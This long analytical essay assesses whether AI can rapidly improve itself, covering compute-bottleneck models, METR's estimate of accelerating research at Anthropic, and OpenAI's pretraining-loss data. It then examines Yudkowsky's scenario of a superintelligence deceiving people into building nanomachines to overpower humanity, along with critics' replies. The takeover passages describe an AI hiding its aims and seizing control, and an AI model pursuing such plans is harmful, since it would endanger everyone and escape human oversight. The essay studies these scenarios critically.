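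Whitfill and Wu collected 27 observations from 2014 to 2024, each covering one year at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic or DeepSeek. They used them to estimate the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which is the percentage rise in computing per employee when pay rises by 1% relative to the price of computing. It is related to ρ by σ = 1/(1−ρ), and a σ below 1 means there is a ceiling.

The first estimate was 2.58, which means there is no ceiling. The second used the number of experiments near the size of the largest models instead of raw computing power, and came out at −0.10. A negative value makes no sense in the model, but the margin of error easily includes zero, which would mean that extra labour alone adds nothing. The same 27 observations therefore support either extreme of the debate, depending on whether researchers need raw computing power or experiments on that scale.

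The data can't show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing, so they assumed it was always a third of training computing, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. In the second version, this means assuming that the number of large experiments never changed. They warn that the estimate "could be badly wrong".

In this model, if σ is above 1, the growth condition is still that λ is greater than β. If σ is below 1, an explosion would require ideas to get easier to find as software improves. In that case human researchers could have set one off without AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

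When σ is exactly 1, between these two cases, limited computing slows progress without capping it. The ratio λ/β must then be multiplied by labour's share of research spending, about a third. Ho and Whitfill note that this brings all their estimates below 1, including the 1.89 for language models. An explosion can therefore fail to happen even without a hard ceiling on progress.

The pace of self-improvement depends heavily on whether small experiments can stand in for large ones. Josephson, in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, reports that the improvements that help large models most are roughly the ones that take the most computing power to find and test. Cunningham and colleagues cite a similar finding, that software progress has been faster for large models than for small ones. They add that this may be partly by choice, since companies expected to have more computing power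 every year and had little reason to look for ideas that work without it.

Luuk, a scientist at the drug company Pfizer, also finds a limit, but for a different reason. In his model, intelligence helps a researcher choose which idea to test, but every test takes the same time. Suppose one idea in a hundred is good. A researcher who spots a good one 10% of the time, and otherwise picks at random, succeeds in about 11% of tests. A perfect researcher succeeds every time, so she is only about nine times faster. But this result depends on the assumption that intelligence can't shorten the tests. Davidson expects smarter researchers to design smaller experiments and stop unpromising ones early, which is easier with software than with a drug trial.

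### Two kinds of improvement

All these models treat AI progress as a single quantity, so in them enough copies of a weak system can do the work of a strong one. Tadepalli, an economist at the research organisation GovAI, separates two things that have to improve. He defines capability as the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency as how much work it does on those tasks per unit of computing power.

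An explosion requires AI both to become more efficient and to learn to do every task. If AI becomes very efficient but still can't do certain tasks, humans have to do them, and the rest of the work has to wait. Thorstad gives a similar example from software: if nine-tenths of a program's work can be made instant and the rest can't be sped up, the program runs only ten times faster. If AI learns to do every task but gets no more efficient, the same computers have to divide their time among more tasks, and the number of artificial researchers doesn't grow.

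Tadepalli calculated a return for capability and another for efficiency, where a return above 1 is enough for an explosion. The return is 3.45 for capability and only 1.07 for efficiency. The efficiency return is so close to 1 because the efficiency of AI software has been growing about 2.5-fold a year, while the staff of leading AI companies has grown about 2.4-fold. Both returns are very uncertain. When he drew the inputs at random from plausible ranges 200,000 times, both returns were above 1 in 49% of cases.

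He warns against reading this as a 49% probability of an explosion, because the ranges only reflect the spread of published evidence. The model also leaves out the computing power needed for experiments and for training new models. That bottleneck, which Davidson and his critics argue about, could still stop an explosion in the cases where Tadepalli's model produces one. The rate of efficiency progress matters most. An explosion occurred in none of the fifth of cases where progress was slowest and in 85% of the fifth where it was fastest.

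Cunningham and colleagues also put the return on research at about 1, using different data. They estimate that for progress to sustain its own acceleration, each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score for AI models that combines many tests, would have to raise research productivity by about 15%. A rough calculation from AI companies' reports gives about 9%, though that figure seems to be rising. One way to check that figure would be to look at how much of their research budgets the companies spend on running AI models as researchers, but Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on this.

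## What AI research at Anthropic and OpenAI shows about limits on self-improvement

Many of the numbers used in arguments about self-improving AI have had to come from factories, drug research and computer chess. In November 2026 METR published an assessment of how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic, and OpenAI published a record of how well its models predict text. Both provide a more direct test of these arguments.

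### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

A METR team equivalent to two or three full-time staff spent 12 August to 29 October 2026 at Anthropic. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on test scores, training, staffing and the use of AI. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment, but Anthropic provided free use of its models for the work.

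METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company's models improved about twice as fast in the year to October 2026 as before, gaining as much on benchmarks, or standard tests, as in the previous two years together. Scores on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other analyses of the scores give figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

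The estimate falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. Bot Mutiny gives METR's two possible explanations: Anthropic may have understated its earlier progress, which would make the recent gains look too large, or its models may be less tuned to the tests than its rivals' are. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone looking only at Anthropic's released models could see a single jump, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise no change of pace. That reading is hard to defend once the unreleased models are included.

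METR's staff were confident that faster growth in training computing didn't cause the acceleration. They guessed that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of it now, but thought other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025. On the simplest reading of that guess, Anthropic without AI would be improving about 1.2 times as fast as it used to. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, cites Anthropic's own figures, in which Claude "leads" more than 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. Claude was leading almost none of the work when the acceleration began, which fits the staff's view that other factors probably mattered more then.

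Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, describing the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Even people who saw the evidence disagreed about it, because much of it had several plausible interpretations. The assessors found no bottleneck that would stop progress from speeding up further over the next year. That finding matters most for an intelligence explosion, but Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks too.

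Anthropic's public statements understated its progress, although one might suspect a company about to sell shares of exaggerating. In an August report, it said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says that Anthropic called it plausible in the private version that the true factor was above 2, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but says they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

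### How much faster the researchers would have to be

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more than that. Ajeya Cotra estimates how much in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Cotra works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment.

A model's abilities depend on the computing used to train it and on how efficiently the software uses that computing. If software normally supplies half of the growth, and computing keeps growing at its old rate, software has to improve three times as fast for the overall growth rate to double. If software supplies more than half, it needs to speed up less. Cotra uses a range of two to three times to allow for doubt about the size of the acceleration and AI's share in it.

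Researchers also need computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that labour and experiments matter equally and that one can partly replace the other, so research output grows with the square root of labour. Making software improve two to three times as fast would then take four to nine times the labour. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so she raises her guess for today's labour multiple to about ten. Anthropic staff, asked informally, say internal models speed them up about twelvefold.

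The agreement between ten and twelve is weaker support than it looks. Cotra's assumption corresponds to a ρ of zero in the bottleneck formula, where extra labour can speed up research without limit. At that value, making research 2.5 times as fast takes about six times the labour. If ρ is −0.5, it takes about 14 times the labour, and research can never go more than four times as fast. The staff's figure falls between six and 14, so it doesn't show whether there is a ceiling.

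The data do count against the lowest limits on the speed-up. A ρ of −1 would cap it at a factor of two, and by Cotra's estimate, Anthropic's software progress may already have sped up by more than that. A defender of such a strong bottleneck could reply that Anthropic also had more computing power for experiments than before, which would raise output by itself.

Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Writing code is only part of research, so Kwa (2026) uses standard economic models to infer a smaller gain, in which coding agents have more than doubled a researcher's output. He assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and some of his colleagues at METR disagree with his conclusion.

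### OpenAI's falling loss

OpenAI's evidence concerns pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in an enormous amount of text. Pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the loss with the sentence "I really like chocolate". A tester gives the model the first three words and takes the negative natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to "chocolate". The loss is the average of these values over all the tokens in a test text. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 50% would have a loss of 0.69.

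*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports the losses of OpenAI's models on some of the company's own code that they hadn't trained on. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wants AI companies to use this measure as a basis for shared safety standards. The table gives some of the losses, as listed in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), and converts each into the typical probability that a model assigns to the correct token.

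| Model | Loss | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| The model that began producing major results in mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
| Level at which OpenAI expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% |

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the losses of the released models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take less than five months at the newer rate and nearly three years at the older one.

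METR could rule out training compute as the cause of Anthropic's acceleration, but nobody can do that from OpenAI's chart because it plots loss against date. Raschka would like to see loss plotted against training compute instead. Larger training runs reduce loss, but each tenfold increase in compute normally produces a smaller reduction than the last, so steady growth in compute should make the line flatten. The line steepened, so OpenAI must have increased its compute unusually fast, found better methods or data, or done some combination of these.

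Model size could explain part of the fall in loss, judging by two older models. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that GPT-4.5, which was larger than the models released around the same time, had about the same loss as the later GPT-5.5. OpenAI could therefore have reached GPT-5.5's level mainly by spending more on computing. The published figures don't show how the company got well below that level.

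The sevenfold figure also depends on a slow starting period. Mowshowitz observes that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. OpenAI's models improved greatly in that time, but nearly all the gains came from later stages of training and from teaching models to reason before answering. When the company began making progress on pretraining again, the loss fell quickly compared with that nearly flat period, but AI progress as a whole didn't become seven times faster.

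In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimates how much progress pretraining loss doesn't capture. He compared open-weight models, which anyone can download, that had the same pretraining loss but came out at different times. Their scores on the Epoch index still rose 52% as fast as those of the best open-weight models. If OpenAI's models behave similarly, which Ivanov thinks is far from certain, about half of recent progress doesn't appear in the loss.

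The measurement may also be flawed. OpenAI admits that its test text is small, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the graph is an artefact, though Mowshowitz doubts it. OpenAI also changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so if the new tokens are longer and OpenAI didn't correct for the change, the graph would understate the earlier progress and exaggerate the later acceleration.

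The published losses also can't show which work was done by AI researchers and which by humans. Pachocki wrote that an "avalanche" of advances in pretraining could conceivably arrive as soon as 2027, so he was still treating it as a future possibility.

### Naam on diminishing returns

Six weeks before METR's assessment, the technologist and novelist Ramez Naam argued in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026) that AI does contribute to its own improvement, but far too weakly to start a runaway process. He estimates that this feedback loop would have to be five to ten times stronger even to sustain itself. Each improvement takes more resources than the last, so companies may need better AI just to keep up their present pace.

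Some economists find a much smaller shortfall. Rough figures from Cunningham and colleagues imply that the loop falls short by a factor of less than two. Naam expects AI to keep improving very fast compared with other technologies. He also admits that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be doing the same.

He argued in part that there was no sign of acceleration, a point METR's assessment has since weakened. Diminishing returns are harder to dismiss, and Cotra's calculation also depends on them. She points out that the human workforce is growing at roughly its old rate, so AI has to help more each year just to keep progress at twice its former speed.

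The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thinks AI research has plenty of easy ideas left. In his essay of 13 November he argues that AI has done best in the parts of mathematics that reward persistence and connections between neighbouring fields, and that AI research rewards the same things. Trying one idea after another is worth more in AI than in mathematics, because an AI company mainly wants to know whether a new training recipe works, while mathematicians want to understand why something is true.

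This is a good reason to expect a burst of discoveries, but such a burst could happen even with diminishing returns. Patel's forecast requires far more than METR found. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), he expects automated research to make as much progress in one year as was made between GPT-3 and GPT-6. Those models came out about six years apart, so progress would have to be about six times as fast as the average over that period. A fourfold limit on research speed would probably rule that out.

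### McGrew on computing power

Bob McGrew, who led research at OpenAI in 2024, thinks a shortage of chips will stop the self-improvement loop. He made the argument on the *No Priors* podcast, and the Ukrainian news site InternetUA summarised it in *Суперінтелект впирається у фізичний світ* (2026). He rejects the popular calculation that automating half of researchers' work doubles the speed of progress, automating 90% makes it ten times faster and automating 99% makes it a hundred times faster. Even in 2024, he said, the number, location and networking of graphics processors limited OpenAI more than the number of engineers did.

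McGrew estimates that companies now get about 35% of the discoveries they could get from their processors. Fully automated researchers might raise that to 90%, a gain of about 2.6 times. He doesn't consider that small, and compares it to the step from GPT-4o to o3, one of OpenAI's first reasoning models. But the gain can happen only once, because even perfect use of the same processors would add just another 11%. After that, further progress requires more hardware. Even an AI that could design a structure to enclose a star would need bulldozers to clear the ground for a data centre and to build the factory that makes bulldozers.

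McGrew's numbers are specific enough to test. Cotra estimates that Anthropic's software is already improving two to three times as fast as before. Yet *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026), an Associated Press report, quotes METR's judgement that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help. If Anthropic resembles the companies McGrew describes, it has already had most of the gain he expects from full automation while still being far from it. In that case, either its acceleration will soon stall or his ceiling on the gain is too low.

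The ceiling may well be too low, because it rests on the assumption that the best possible use of the processors is fixed. As Davidson argued, more efficient software lets the same processors run more experiments. McGrew's experience at OpenAI is a reason to doubt that small experiments can always replace large ones.

Patel offers an example in which computing power doesn't seem to have been the obstacle. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, dates from 2017. Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, has explained to him how someone could have invented it two years earlier, since many researchers had already recognised the value of its central technique. If Douglas is right, the field lost two years because nobody had combined the existing ideas, and tireless artificial researchers might have done so sooner. However, it is much easier to see how to combine them in hindsight,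 and testing a new design on a 2017 model took far less computing power than testing one on a 2026 model.

### Salvaggio on the "self"

In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), Eryk Salvaggio asks what the "self" is in self-improvement. A self-improvement loop needs some signal of which changes are improvements, and when people leave the loop, something has to replace their judgement. In coding and mathematics, a computer can often check the answer, and companies train models intensively on such tasks. Salvaggio accepts that the resulting gains are real but doesn't think they imply progress in the other abilities that research requires, such as choosing a question.

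METR has the same worry about its own result. Its estimate covers "well-specified tasks", which a program or a language model can grade. The assessors said progress on messier work might not have sped up as much.

Salvaggio also compares a closed loop to a microphone placed in front of its own loudspeaker. Copies of one model have the same training, so a large group of them may converge on the same ideas. His best evidence is an experiment from the summer of 2026. Researchers asked AI agents to investigate questions from unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents had to design the experiments, run them and interpret the results, and the researchers graded the work. The agents could handle the engineering, but they made poor use of feedback and kept going when an approach had plainly failed.

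Patel answers that AI research has good signals of its own. A computer can check pretraining loss exactly, and researchers can also measure how quickly a model masters an unfamiliar video game and how many open mathematical problems it solves. He adds that improvements found on narrow tasks often carry over to other tasks. Researchers invented the transformer for translation, and it also worked for images. They developed reasoning models on school mathematics and simple coding problems before using them much more widely.

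Cindy Wu objected that most of the work is in defining a good measure and finding the data to improve on it. Patel replied with a study that he and Jerry Han, a Princeton student, did comparing training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026. Better data explained more of the progress in pretraining than better designs did, and most of the improvement in data came from better filtering and synthetic text. Machine-learning researchers can do that work without expertise in any other subject, so Patel expects that AI will be able to do it too.

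He has the stronger argument about narrowness. A system that could only reduce pretraining loss would still make its successors better at many things. But Ivanov estimates that the loss captures only about half of progress, and a good measure doesn't help an agent that can't tell when to abandon an idea. People at Anthropic still make many of those decisions. The speed-up so far has been at a company where people and models work together, and nobody has yet measured how fast the models would improve without the people.

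### Acceleration without an explosion, so far

In an intelligence explosion, the pace of progress keeps rising. METR's estimate compares two average paces, and Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's losses, so neither result shows whether the pace is still rising. After a year or less, a single step up to a faster pace looks much like the start of a curve that keeps getting steeper. Naam and McGrew would expect the line to level off as ideas get harder to find or chips run short. If progress is compounding, the year to October 2027 should bring clearly more than the two years' worth of progress made in the year before.

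Waiting for that comparison could be dangerous. Cotra calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. METR's staff saw evidence about bottlenecks that might narrow the possibilities, but the public has seen only their conclusion. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Daniel Kokotajlo gave it more than 50%.

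## The superintelligence that designs nanotechnology by thought alone

Even if an intelligence explosion happened, the result would be a program running on computers that people own, power and repair. To do without people, it would need its own way of making things. Yudkowsky's answer is molecular nanotechnology. In his scenario, the AI designs molecular machines, gets people to make the first parts without telling them what the parts are for, and uses those parts to build better machines.

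In a 2008 chapter for a book on global catastrophes, Yudkowsky argued that an AI would look for "rapid infrastructure", a way to rearrange the physical world about as fast as it thinks. Tiny machines work quickly, and the atoms they build with are identical and available everywhere. He imagined the AI having such machines about a week after it learned to predict how proteins fold. To a mind running a million times faster than ours, that week would feel like 19,000 years. Yudkowsky said this was just a plan he had thought up, and he expected a superintelligence to find a better one.

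In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky's long 2022 list of reasons to expect disaster, the machines have become "diamondoid bacteria". The list is on the website of MIRI, the research institute he co-founded. The machines are made of a diamond-like material, copy themselves using air and sunlight, and spread around the world before killing everyone at once. He calls this a "lower-bound model", meaning that a superintelligence could do at least this much.

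But a lower bound has to be achievable. Yudkowsky relies on detailed studies of what nanotechnology could do, the best known being Drexler's *Nanosystems*. Drexler calculated how finished machines would perform, but a forecast of a week depends on how long it would take to make the first one, which his calculations don't cover.

The scenario therefore assumes that thinking can replace most experiments. Yudkowsky defends this assumption by arguing that a much smarter mind could learn from much less evidence. In theory, the answer to one yes-or-no question can rule out half of the remaining possibilities, so twenty well-chosen questions could pick out one hypothesis from a million. A single photograph contains as much data as millions of such answers. But the data have to be relevant to the question, and no number of photographs of diamond rings would reveal how two particular molecules behave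 when a machine pushes them together.

### Kelly on "thinkism"

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, attacks an early version of the scenario in *Thinkism* (2008). He quotes an essay from the Singularity Institute, as MIRI was then called. In it, an AI absorbs the internet's spare computing power in a few hours, solves protein folding in a few more, and receives the parts of its first nanodevice two days later. Kelly asks what would really happen the day after such an AI appeared, and answers "not much".

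Kevin Kelly gave the name "thinkism" to the belief that problems can be solved by intelligence alone. He argues that nobody could work out how cells age by reading everything scientists have published, because much of the necessary data doesn't exist yet. Physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would still need a collider to learn anything new about particles. Simulations would help, but someone has to check them against the real thing, and experiments on living organisms take days, months or years.

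Kelly accepts that AI would speed science up. His argument is strong against the idea of instant discovery, but it doesn't justify telling readers they "can relax", since an AI that needed two years of experiments could still be very dangerous. He also chose unusually slow and expensive examples. Molecules react in a tiny fraction of a second, so most of the time in a nanotechnology experiment goes on preparation, which a clever planner might shorten.

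One step of the scenario, predicting how proteins fold, has since come true. In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted the shapes of many proteins about as accurately as laboratory methods, using ordinary computers. Yudkowsky recalls critics who doubted that even a superintelligence could predict folding without a computer the size of a planet. But AlphaFold 2 had learned from roughly 170,000 structures that scientists had determined by experiment over half a century, and nobody has a comparable collection of results for molecular machines.

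Some readers who sympathised with Yudkowsky were also uncomfortable. The LessWrong post *For FAI* asked whether nanotechnology was the best example to use, because seeing the physics "swept under the rug" set off "every crackpot alarm I have".

### Ten months with diamond

In *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots*, the blogger and computational physicist titotal (2023) traces the phrase "diamondoid bacteria" to a September 2021 tweet by Yudkowsky and reports finding no scientific paper that used it. The nearest real subject is diamond mechanosynthesis, building diamond by using a tool to push carbon atoms into place. Freitas and Merkle started the Nanofactory Collaboration in the early 2000s to develop it. They hoped to be assembling complex structures in large numbers by 2023 and selling nanofactories by 2030.

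As far as titotal could tell, every publication on the group's list was theory or computer simulation. Philip Moriarty of the University of Nottingham led the only experimental team that took part. He had written a detailed critique of the idea in 2004 but thought it worth testing. His team began in 2008 and gave up on diamond after ten months, with only a few blurred images of its surface. Diamond is so hard that it spoils the tip of the microscope, and restoring the tip is slow. Without clear images, nobody could have told whether an atom had landed in the right place.

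The team never managed to place even a few carbon atoms on diamond. It moved to silicon, which is much easier to work with, and built a mechanical switch from silicon surface atoms. titotal found hardly any work on diamond mechanosynthesis after 2013.

The theorists had compared designs for the tool in great detail, but the project stopped because of a practical problem with the microscope. titotal considers this the kind of obstacle theorists easily miss. A superintelligence might have foreseen it, but would have had little evidence to work from, because hardly anyone had tried to image diamond in that way.

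titotal guesses that nanofactories of this kind are at least 60 years away at the current pace, if they are possible at all. Moriarty agreed that Yudkowsky's scenario was a very long way off. In 1990 researchers at IBM had spelled out the company's name in xenon atoms, and 33 years later nobody had used such a microscope to assemble even a crude three-dimensional object. Yudkowsky had guessed in 1999 that molecular nanotechnology would arrive by 2010.

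In a comment under titotal's post, Yudkowsky wrote that he now mostly talks about "covalently bonded" bacteria. Covalent bonds are the strong bonds that hold the atoms of a molecule together. He changed the term because "diamondoid" led people to object that nobody knows how to build diamond mechanically. The new term allows for many more materials, which improves the odds that one of them would work, but it doesn't provide a method for building with any of them.

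### Why simulation falls short

Physicists already know the laws that govern atoms, so an AI could try to calculate what it can't look up. But the computation needed for an exact answer grows exponentially with the number of particles. Suppose each particle can be in one of two states, up or down. Two particles have four possible combinations, three have eight, and n have 2ⁿ. In quantum mechanics all the combinations can be present at once, each with its own number, so an ordinary computer needs 2ⁿ numbers to store the full state.

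For 50 particles, the list has about 10¹⁵ numbers and would fill some 18 million gigabytes. For 300 particles, it has about 2×10⁹⁰ numbers, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Drexler's simple replicator of 1986 had well over 100 million atoms, most of them with several electrons each. A list for that many particles would not fit into any conventional computer, however intelligent the AI. A large quantum computer could avoid much of the problem, because its parts can hold combined states of this kind, but the AI would need access to one.

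Chemists use approximations instead. One common method, density functional theory, works with the density of electrons at each point in space rather than with every combination of electron positions. The computing required by the standard form of the method grows roughly with the cube of the number of atoms, so simulating ten times as many atoms takes about a thousand times as long. titotal writes that high-quality simulations can take days or weeks even on supercomputers.

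Approximations also introduce errors, and a small error in energy can change which way a reaction goes. Freitas and Merkle's group simulated a tool that was supposed to leave two carbon atoms on a diamond surface. In one paper's simulations, the best version of the tool pulled the atoms away again four times out of five. In a later paper's more advanced simulation, the tool succeeded every time, which titotal finds surprising. Only an experiment could have settled which result was right, and the project never got that far.

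Defenders reply that engineers seldom need exact answers. *Think Twice* (2013), a response to Kelly, predicts that an AI would use detailed simulations to find rules of thumb, check those rules against reality, and apply them at enormous speed. Engineers already design bridges with such rules, without simulating the atoms in the steel.

Stiff materials make this easier because a stiff part stays where the designer puts it, which is much of diamond's appeal. One of titotal's commenters added that machines made of softer materials would work much like living cells, with parts that drift, fail and need constant repair. Yudkowsky's AI starts with proteins and ends with diamond, so it has to deal with the problems of both. Proteins are easy to make, but their behaviour is harder to predict because they bend and wobble. Nobody knows how to build diamond machines, although their behaviour would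 be fairly easy to predict.

Chaos is another limit on prediction. In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. If the error doubles every d days, a forecast remains useful for

t = d · log₂(E / e),

where e is the error at the start and E is the largest error one can tolerate. Suppose errors double every day and a forecast becomes useless once its error has grown a thousandfold. It lasts about ten days. Measuring the starting conditions a thousand times more accurately adds only another ten days, and measuring them a million times more accurately adds twenty.

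Molecules in a warm liquid collide chaotically, so no computer could predict the path of any one molecule for long. But averages such as temperature and pressure remain predictable, and most machines depend only on averages. Chaos is therefore a bigger obstacle to forecasting the weather, or perhaps how people will react to an AI's plans, than to designing a nanomachine.

### Doing more with fewer experiments

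Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, answer the point about experiments in *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, part of an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They concede that minds thinking a thousand times faster than ours might not produce technology a thousand times faster. They compare this to a three-hour shopping trip that includes two hours of travel on horseback. A car ten times faster than the horse would cut the trip to 72 minutes, and even with instant travel the shopping would still take an hour.

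But they argue that a clever mind could spend less time on physical experiments. It could notice that existing data contain the answer, think of a quicker test, or run many rough tests at once. If it couldn't decide between ten theories, it could skip the test and build a device that would work whichever was true.

*Think Twice* gives an example of parallel testing from drug research, a robotic system that could test 1,536 compounds at once. A thousand experiments lasting a week each would take 19 years if a laboratory did them one after another, but ten weeks in ten rounds of a hundred. Working in parallel doesn't help when each experiment depends on the result of the last, and it can't make a single experiment shorter. The total time is the number of rounds multiplied by the length of a round. Intelligence can reduce the number of rounds by choosing better experiments, and can sometimes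 shorten each round.

Yudkowsky and Soares cite the Human Genome Project as a case where people kept removing bottlenecks. The project still took 13 of its planned 15 years, although most of the mapping took place in the last two years, with better methods and equipment. Much larger gains came afterwards, as companies developed new machines, and a laboratory can now sequence a person's genome in about a day.

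Their other main example is Einstein. Astronomers confirmed in 1919 that the sun bends starlight as general relativity predicts, but Yudkowsky and Soares argue that careful thinkers could already have accepted the theory because it explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit. Einstein did learn a great deal from existing data, but his theory comes down to a few equations that apply everywhere, whereas the behaviour of a cell or a microscope tip depends on thousands of particular details, and someone has to measure many of them.

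*Think Twice* gives another example of learning from little evidence, a study in which half the people recognised Napoleon from a portrait of just 42 pixels. They could do this because they had seen his face before and only had to pick it out from the faces they knew. The study is therefore better evidence that stored knowledge is useful than that it is unnecessary.

### A million superintelligences and a few years

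In the comments on titotal's post, Daniel Kokotajlo agreed that ordinary human science probably wouldn't produce a nanofactory within our lifetimes, but asked whether a million superintelligences could do it in a few years. He expected them to have plenty of brilliant ideas but to be limited by either experimental data or computing power for simulations. He put the chance of some very powerful nanofactory at about 50%, and the chance of one made of diamond-like material at about 5%.

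titotal was also more than 95% confident that something self-replicating and more impressive than bacteria is possible, without knowing how much more impressive. They disagreed about speed. titotal thought an AI working in secret would face a dilemma: if it hired people to do the experiments, the work would go at a human pace, and if it wanted a fully automated laboratory, people would first have to spend years building one.

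Kokotajlo replied that he wasn't assuming secrecy. He thought that an AI with a nation of obedient people to do its physical work might have an automated laboratory within a year or two. titotal doubted that so many people would keep quiet, and asked why an AI that could control them would need nanotechnology. That question is a strong objection to using nanotechnology to explain how an AI gains power. Nanotechnology is what lets the AI in Yudkowsky's original scenario overpower everyone with nothing but an internet connection, whereas Kokotajlo's AI already has the loyalty of a country before the experiments begin.

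Kokotajlo admitted that he had made up his 50% figure and said titotal's numbers were no better. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* proposes a more careful method, in which researchers choose a specific technology, state their assumptions about the AI, such as how many copies exist and what equipment they control, and then estimate how long the technology would take to develop. Such an estimate for a nanofactory would be much easier to criticise than a percentage.

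### Starting from biology, or doing without nanotechnology

An AI could save some work by starting with living things, according to *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, another part of Yudkowsky and Soares's supplement. Algae are tiny solar-powered factories that can double in number in less than a day, and ribosomes build proteins to order. An AI could use these to make tools for stronger materials.

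Yudkowsky and Soares add that evolution often leaves poor designs uncorrected. In a giraffe, the nerve from the brain to the throat runs down the neck and back up again, a detour of several metres inherited from fish. An engineer could reroute it, but evolution works in steps too small for that. This is a good reason to think life falls short of what is physically possible, but it doesn't show that a better design would be quick to find. Engineers who have studied the giraffe for years still can't build a better giraffe.

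titotal also questions whether biology would help with the hardest step. A machine made of proteins wobbles, so it seems a worse way to hold a delicate tool than the computer-controlled equipment that laboratories already have. Much of the disagreement goes back to the dispute between Drexler and Smalley over what such tools could do.

Yudkowsky and Soares call nanotechnology "mostly like a cognitive challenge" and don't expect the testing to take very long. They describe this as their best guess and say their book's argument doesn't depend on it. The book's takeover story doesn't assume a general ability to build things atom by atom. This makes their case stronger, because a reader who sides with Smalley can't dismiss the whole argument on that ground.

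The LessWrong post *If Drexler Is Wrong, He May as Well Be Right* argues that it hardly matters whether something close to Drexler's nanotechnology is possible, though its author, who claims little knowledge of physics, believes it is. If life is already as good as tiny machines can get, an AI could design organisms that build large machines, as humans do. If that is too difficult, it could use robotic factories that make more robotic factories, which plainly break no physical law. The post cites an estimate that such factories could double in number about every five weeks.

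At that rate, growing a millionfold would take about two years, compared with little more than half an hour for Freitas's gray goo. Drexler "may as well be right" about where things could end up, but people would have far more time to react. One commenter pointed out that everyone would notice the factories, so an AI that depended on them would have to stay on good terms with people until the factories could run by themselves. Another asked about the long stage when machines can make most of their own parts but still need electronics and other supplies from outside. The same commenter guessed that a machine shop working alone would take about five years to copy even the parts it could make.

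### Theorems, proteins and drugs

In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed thinking about these limits in terms of the "marginal returns to intelligence". Economists ask how much one more worker or machine adds to output when everything else stays the same, and Amodei suggested asking the same about intelligence. The returns are low when something else limits the work, such as slow experiments, missing data, chaos, laws or physics.

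Amodei argued that these limits would prevent a superintelligence from transforming the world in days but would not make it useless. He expected AI to find ways round many of them over time, and predicted that it could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10. If nanotechnology sped up by the same factor of ten, titotal's minimum of 60 years would shrink to six.

In results from 2026, the returns are higher in mathematics than in other fields. In October OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous problem about how well computers can approximate the answers to hard questions. *The Mathocalypse* (2026), a blog post by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, reports that the proof came with a version for Lean, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows. In November a system built by the startup Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson–Ambainis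 conjecture, about the limits of quantum computers, on the third day of a run, according to The Quantum Insider's *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (2026).

Thinkism, as Kelly called it, works in mathematics. A computer can find a proof and check it, and a failed attempt uses only computing time. The same is true of Go. Yudkowsky often points out that AlphaZero surpassed everything humans knew about Go after about a day of playing against itself, but this was possible because a computer can follow the rules of the game exactly and play it thousands of times a minute.

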